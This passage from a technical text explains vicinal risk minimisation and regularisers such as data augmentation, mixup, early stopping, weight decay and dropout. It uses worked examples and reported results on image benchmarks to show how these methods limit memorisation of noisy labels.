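ERM treats the training set as if it were the whole distribution $D$:

$$\hat D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \delta_{(x_i,y_i)}$$

Here $\delta$ puts all its probability on a single point. A photograph that differs from a training photograph in one pixel has probability zero under $\hat D$, although under $D$ it may be just as likely as the original. Vicinal risk minimisation (VRM), which Vapnik proposed and Chapelle, Weston and colleagues, in *Vicinal Risk Minimization*, developed, spreads each point over a neighbourhood, or vicinity, $\nu$. The model then has to minimise

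$$\hat R_\nu(f)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \mathbb{E}_{(\tilde x,\tilde y)\sim \nu(\cdot\mid x_i,y_i)}\left[\ell(f(\tilde x),\tilde y)\right]$$

If every neighbourhood shrinks to its own training point, this is the empirical risk again.

The lookup table for CIFAR-10 has an empirical risk of zero. Suppose the neighbourhood of each training photograph consists of copies with a little random noise in the pixels. A noisy copy almost never matches a stored image exactly, so the table outputs "cat" and has a vicinal risk of 90%, the same as its error on new images.

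However, small neighbourhoods don't stop a model from memorising wrong labels. If a ship is labelled "frog", all its noisy copies have that label too. The model can predict "ship" for it only if the neighbourhoods are wide enough to overlap with those of correctly labelled ships.

For linear regression, the effect of Gaussian neighbourhoods has an exact form. If the noise has variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction, the average squared error on example $i$ is

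$$(y_i-\langle w,x_i\rangle)^2+\sigma^2\|w\|^2$$

which is ridge regression. For the single example $x=(2,1)$, $y=5$, the best weights are $(2,1)$ multiplied by $5/(5+\sigma^2)$. With $\sigma^2=1$ they are about $(1.67, 0.83)$. As $\sigma^2$ shrinks towards zero they approach $(2,1)$, the shortest perfect fit, which gradient descent from zero also reaches. Linear classifiers behave similarly. Chapelle and colleagues cite a proof by Tong and Koller that, on separable data, vanishing neighbourhoods lead to the maximum-margin separator. In these linear models, the implicit bias of gradient descent thus has the same effect as a tiny neighbourhood around every example.

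Wider neighbourhoods can give a lower test error than this limit. With 80 training examples from a breast cancer dataset, the maximum-margin separator had a test error of 5.4%, and VRM had 3.7% when each neighbourhood's width depended on the distance to the nearest examples. A standard support vector machine that tolerates some errors had 4.0%, so most of the improvement did not require VRM.

### Data augmentation

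Random noise is a poor description of how photographs vary, so engineers choose each photograph's neighbourhood by hand, for instance by including its mirror image and slightly shifted or cropped versions. Chapelle and colleagues describe such neighbourhoods as stretched in the directions that leave the label unchanged. Training on these neighbourhoods rules out any fit that labels a ship correctly but its mirror image wrongly, even though such a fit can have the same empirical risk on the original images as a better one.

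The choice of neighbourhood matters a great deal. In *Towards Understanding Why Data Augmentation Improves Generalization*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) trained two convolutional networks on CIFAR-100 with different kinds of augmentation. The table gives their test accuracy, including with mixup, which averages pairs of images.

| Augmentation | VGG-16 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.69% | 73.75% |
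| Changes of colour | 64.20% | 74.34% |
| Mixup | 67.41% | 75.55% |
| Random cropping | 69.27% | 77.83% |
| Random cropping and mixup | 71.39% | 79.59% |

Li and colleagues explain the benefit of cropping with a model in which either of two features is enough to recognise a class, such as the nose or the tail of an aeroplane. They prove that a small convolutional network trained without augmentation learns only one of the features and misclassifies about half of the images in which only one is prominent. Cropping sometimes removes the feature the network already uses, so the network has to learn the other as well.

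### Mixup

Augmentation by hand requires knowing which changes leave the label alone. Zhang and colleagues proposed mixup in 2017 as a neighbourhood that needs no such knowledge. It replaces training examples with weighted averages of random pairs:

$$\tilde x=\lambda x_i+(1-\lambda)x_j,\qquad \tilde y=\lambda y_i+(1-\lambda)y_j$$

Suppose $\lambda=0.7$, the first image is a frog and the second is a ship. If a pixel has red, green and blue values of (60, 140, 40) in the frog and (160, 180, 220) in the ship, its value in the mixture is (90, 152, 94). The label becomes 70% frog and 30% ship. A network minimises its loss by predicting exactly these proportions, but the loss is still 0.61 because the target is split between two classes.

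The weight $\lambda$ is random, and a setting $\alpha$ controls how strongly images mix. At $\alpha=1$, every value of $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 is equally likely. El-Laham, Dalmasso and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mixup Regularization* that the method becomes ERM as $\alpha$ approaches zero, and averages every pair equally as $\alpha$ grows without limit.

Zhang and colleagues expected strong mixing to make wrong labels harder to memorise, because it produces training inputs further from the original examples. They replaced half of the CIFAR-10 training labels with random ones, kept all the test labels correct, and trained a ResNet-18 for 200 passes. The table shows the best setting they tried for each method.

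| Method | Test error, best pass | Test error, last pass | Training error, original labels | Training error, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 18.8% | 44.6% | 0.26% | 0.64% |
| Dropout | 14.1% | 15.5% | 12.71% | 86.98% |
| Mixup | 11.3% | 12.7% | 5.84% | 85.71% |
| Mixup and dropout | 10.9% | 10.9% | 7.56% | 87.90% |

The ERM network memorised nearly all the random labels. The mixup network's predictions differed from 86% of them, close to the 90% expected of a network that always predicts the true label.

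With clean labels the gains were smaller. On ImageNet, mixup lowered the error by between 0.2 and 1.5 percentage points, with the largest gain for a ResNet-50 trained for 200 passes instead of 90. On CIFAR-10, it lowered the error of a ResNet-18 from 5.6% to 4.2%. Mixing the labels was essential to this gain. When Zhang and colleagues mixed the images but kept the label of the dominant one, the error stayed at 5.17% or higher, about the same as for ERM.

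### Why mixup works, and how much of the gain remains

*Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (Hanselle, Margraf and colleagues, 2026) proves that mixup has no effect on linear regression with an intercept. A linear model that fits two examples exactly also fits every mixture of them, so every perfect fit still has zero loss, including fits to random labels. Mixup can affect a neural network because a neural network's output usually bends between training points, and with mixup those bends raise the loss.

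Mixup can also mislead when the true relationship is nonlinear. Hanselle and colleagues give the example of three points, $(-1,1)$, $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, which the curve $y=x^2$ fits exactly. An equal mixture of the first and third has input 0 and label 1, which contradicts the second point, whose label is 0. *A Survey on Mixup Augmentations and Beyond* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes several methods for avoiding such conflicts, known as "manifold intrusion".

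Mixup creates label noise of its own, and a network that trains for long enough fits it. In *Over-training with Mixup May Hurt Generalization* (2023), Liu, Wang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with mixup and with ERM, for up to 1,600 passes and without other augmentation. The mixup network's test accuracy began to fall after about 200 passes, while the ERM network's did not. They conclude that the mixup objective has a "wrong" solution, and that mixup helps because training only partly minimises the objective.

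Li and colleagues instead argue that mixup helps because it weakens the useful features of an image and adds distracting ones from another, so the network has to learn the useful features more strongly. Their theorem predicts better accuracy on unusually noisy test images but no change on ordinary ones. But in their CIFAR-100 experiments, mixup raised accuracy on ordinary test images by 1.8 to 3.7 percentage points, so the theorem explains only part of the effect.

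Much of mixup's advantage over ERM with wrong labels comes from training ERM past its best point. Hanselle and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with 25% label noise and measured the error against correct labels. Mixup's advantage was 1.8 percentage points after 60 passes, 5.9 after 120 and 7.2 after 180, but 1.9 when they used validation data to choose the length of each run. Similarly, in the 2017 results, ERM ended 32 percentage points behind mixup, but stopping it at its best pass would have recovered 26 of them. That figure is optimistic because the best pass was chosen by test error.

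Mixup is now mainly used together with other methods. Hanselle and colleagues tested every combination of five methods on CIFAR-10 images with blur, fog and other corruptions that were absent from training.

| Training | Error on corrupted images |
|---|---|
| ERM | 24.8% |
| Mixup | 23.8% |
| Adversarial training with small perturbations | 20.8% |
| Mixup and adversarial training | 18.1% |
| Both, with label smoothing | 15.7% |

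The last row shows the best of 32 combinations, chosen in hindsight, and the best combination varied with the kind of corruption. Mixup can also make a network's confidence more accurate. In *Beyond Dark Knowledge*, Medina, Honeine and colleagues (2026) used it while training small networks to imitate larger ones, and reported overconfidence about a tenth of the baseline's.

### Early stopping

Early stopping keeps the training objective unchanged but ends training before the network has fitted all the training data. It works when the network learns shared patterns before it fits individual wrong labels.

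Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, studied early stopping for linear classifiers with noisy labels and more dimensions than examples. Without stopping, the weights grow indefinitely and the model becomes ever more confident. If the correct label for some input is $+1$ with probability 80%, a model that predicts 80% has an average loss of 0.50 and one that predicts 99.99% has an average loss of 1.84. The loss keeps rising with confidence, even though all these models choose the same label. Wu and colleagues proved that the excess loss of a suitably stopped model tends to zero as the data grow, while that of the fully trained model is unbounded. They also proved that, for a broad class of problems, a model that fits every label needs exponentially many examples to get close to the lowest possible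 error rate, whereas the stopped model needs only polynomially many.

Stopping training early also resembles penalising large weights. When the stopping time is matched to the penalty strength, the two methods give weight vectors whose lengths have a ratio between 0.585 and 3.415 and whose directions differ by at most 45 degrees.

The best stopping time in these theorems depends on the true weights, which nobody knows, so in practice engineers hold back some data and stop training when the error on it is lowest. Short runs can misrank training methods. In Hanselle and colleagues' experiments with noisy labels, the ranking of training set-ups after 20 passes through the data was close to the reverse of the ranking after 180, because regularised networks improve more slowly.

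### Weight decay, dropout and removing duplicates

Weight decay, one of Vapnik's ways to carry out SRM, favours fits with short weight vectors. Chapelle and colleagues showed that, for linear classifiers, using Gaussian neighbourhoods of width $\sigma$ around the training points is nearly equivalent to fixing the length of the weight vector at $1/\sigma$, so shorter vectors correspond to wider neighbourhoods. In the 2017 CIFAR-10 experiments, fivefold stronger weight decay lowered the ERM network's error from 5.53% to 5.18%, but raised the mixup network's from 4.24% to 4.68%. Weight decay and mixup have partly the same effect, and using both can restrict a network too much.

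Dropout makes it harder for a network to store a label in a few units, since any of them may be missing at the next step. When half the training labels were randomised, dropout cut the final test error from 44.6% to 15.5%, but the network misclassified 12.7% of the training examples that kept their original labels.

Removing duplicates changes the training data instead of the model. Deleting 99 of a passage's 100 copies cuts its weight in the empirical risk a hundredfold. In the Hubble experiment on language models, recall rose with the number of copies, so removing copies would probably reduce recitation, though the experiment did not test removal. Even a single copy can leave a trace in the model, as some of the inserted test questions did.

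### What the remedies cost

A network that is restrained too much underfits, failing to learn even the patterns that generalise. Zhang and colleagues found that on ImageNet, mixup helped with $\alpha$ between 0.1 and 0.4 but caused underfitting at large values. On recordings of spoken commands, mixup cut a larger network's error from 4.6% to 3.4% but raised a small network's from 10.3% to as much as 11.3%. In Hanselle and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, strong settings of every method worsened validation performance overall.

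Reducing memorisation can also lower accuracy on rare cases. Hanselle and colleagues note that an example with a high loss may be mislabelled or merely rare. Suppose a training set contains 1,000 mislabelled images and 1,000 unusual images with correct labels. A method that fits none of these 2,000 images avoids the harm from the wrong labels but loses what the model could have learned from the unusual images, which by Feldman's argument can be considerable.

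It can even help to give rare examples more weight instead of suppressing them. On Waterbirds, the smallest group has 56 of the 4,795 training images. ERM correctly classified 76.6% of test images in its worst group. When Hanselle and colleagues gave more weight to the groups with the highest loss, this rose to 82.4%, and average accuracy rose from 91.0% to 93.3%. They knew which group each image belonged to. Without such labels, rare examples are harder to tell from mistakes.

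The third drawback is that augmentation requires knowledge of the domain. Mirroring suits photographs of animals but turns a "b" into a "d". Mixup only partly avoids this problem, because it assumes that a blend of two inputs should have a blend of their labels. Words cannot be averaged directly, but Jin and colleagues describe methods that mix the lists of numbers a network uses to represent them.

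### A replacement for ERM, or the bias it lacks?

*Generalization Bounds for Vicinal Risk Minimization Principle* (Zhang, Hsieh and Tao, 2018) shows that VRM is still ERM in form, but with a modified loss that averages the original loss over the neighbourhood of each training example. The paper's bounds support Vapnik's argument that VRM can succeed if either the class of models has low capacity, as in the classical theory, or the neighbourhoods describe the data well.

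The second way is an assumption about which unseen inputs share a label, which is an inductive bias. Data augmentation adds this bias through the training examples, and weight decay adds it through the objective. Early stopping relies on a bias that training already has, because it helps only if the network learns the general pattern before it memorises examples. So none of these methods removes the need for an inductive bias.

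Mixup's inventors presented it as going beyond ERM, but in Liu and colleagues' experiments, minimising its objective too thoroughly made predictions worse, much as fitting every wrong label does under ERM.
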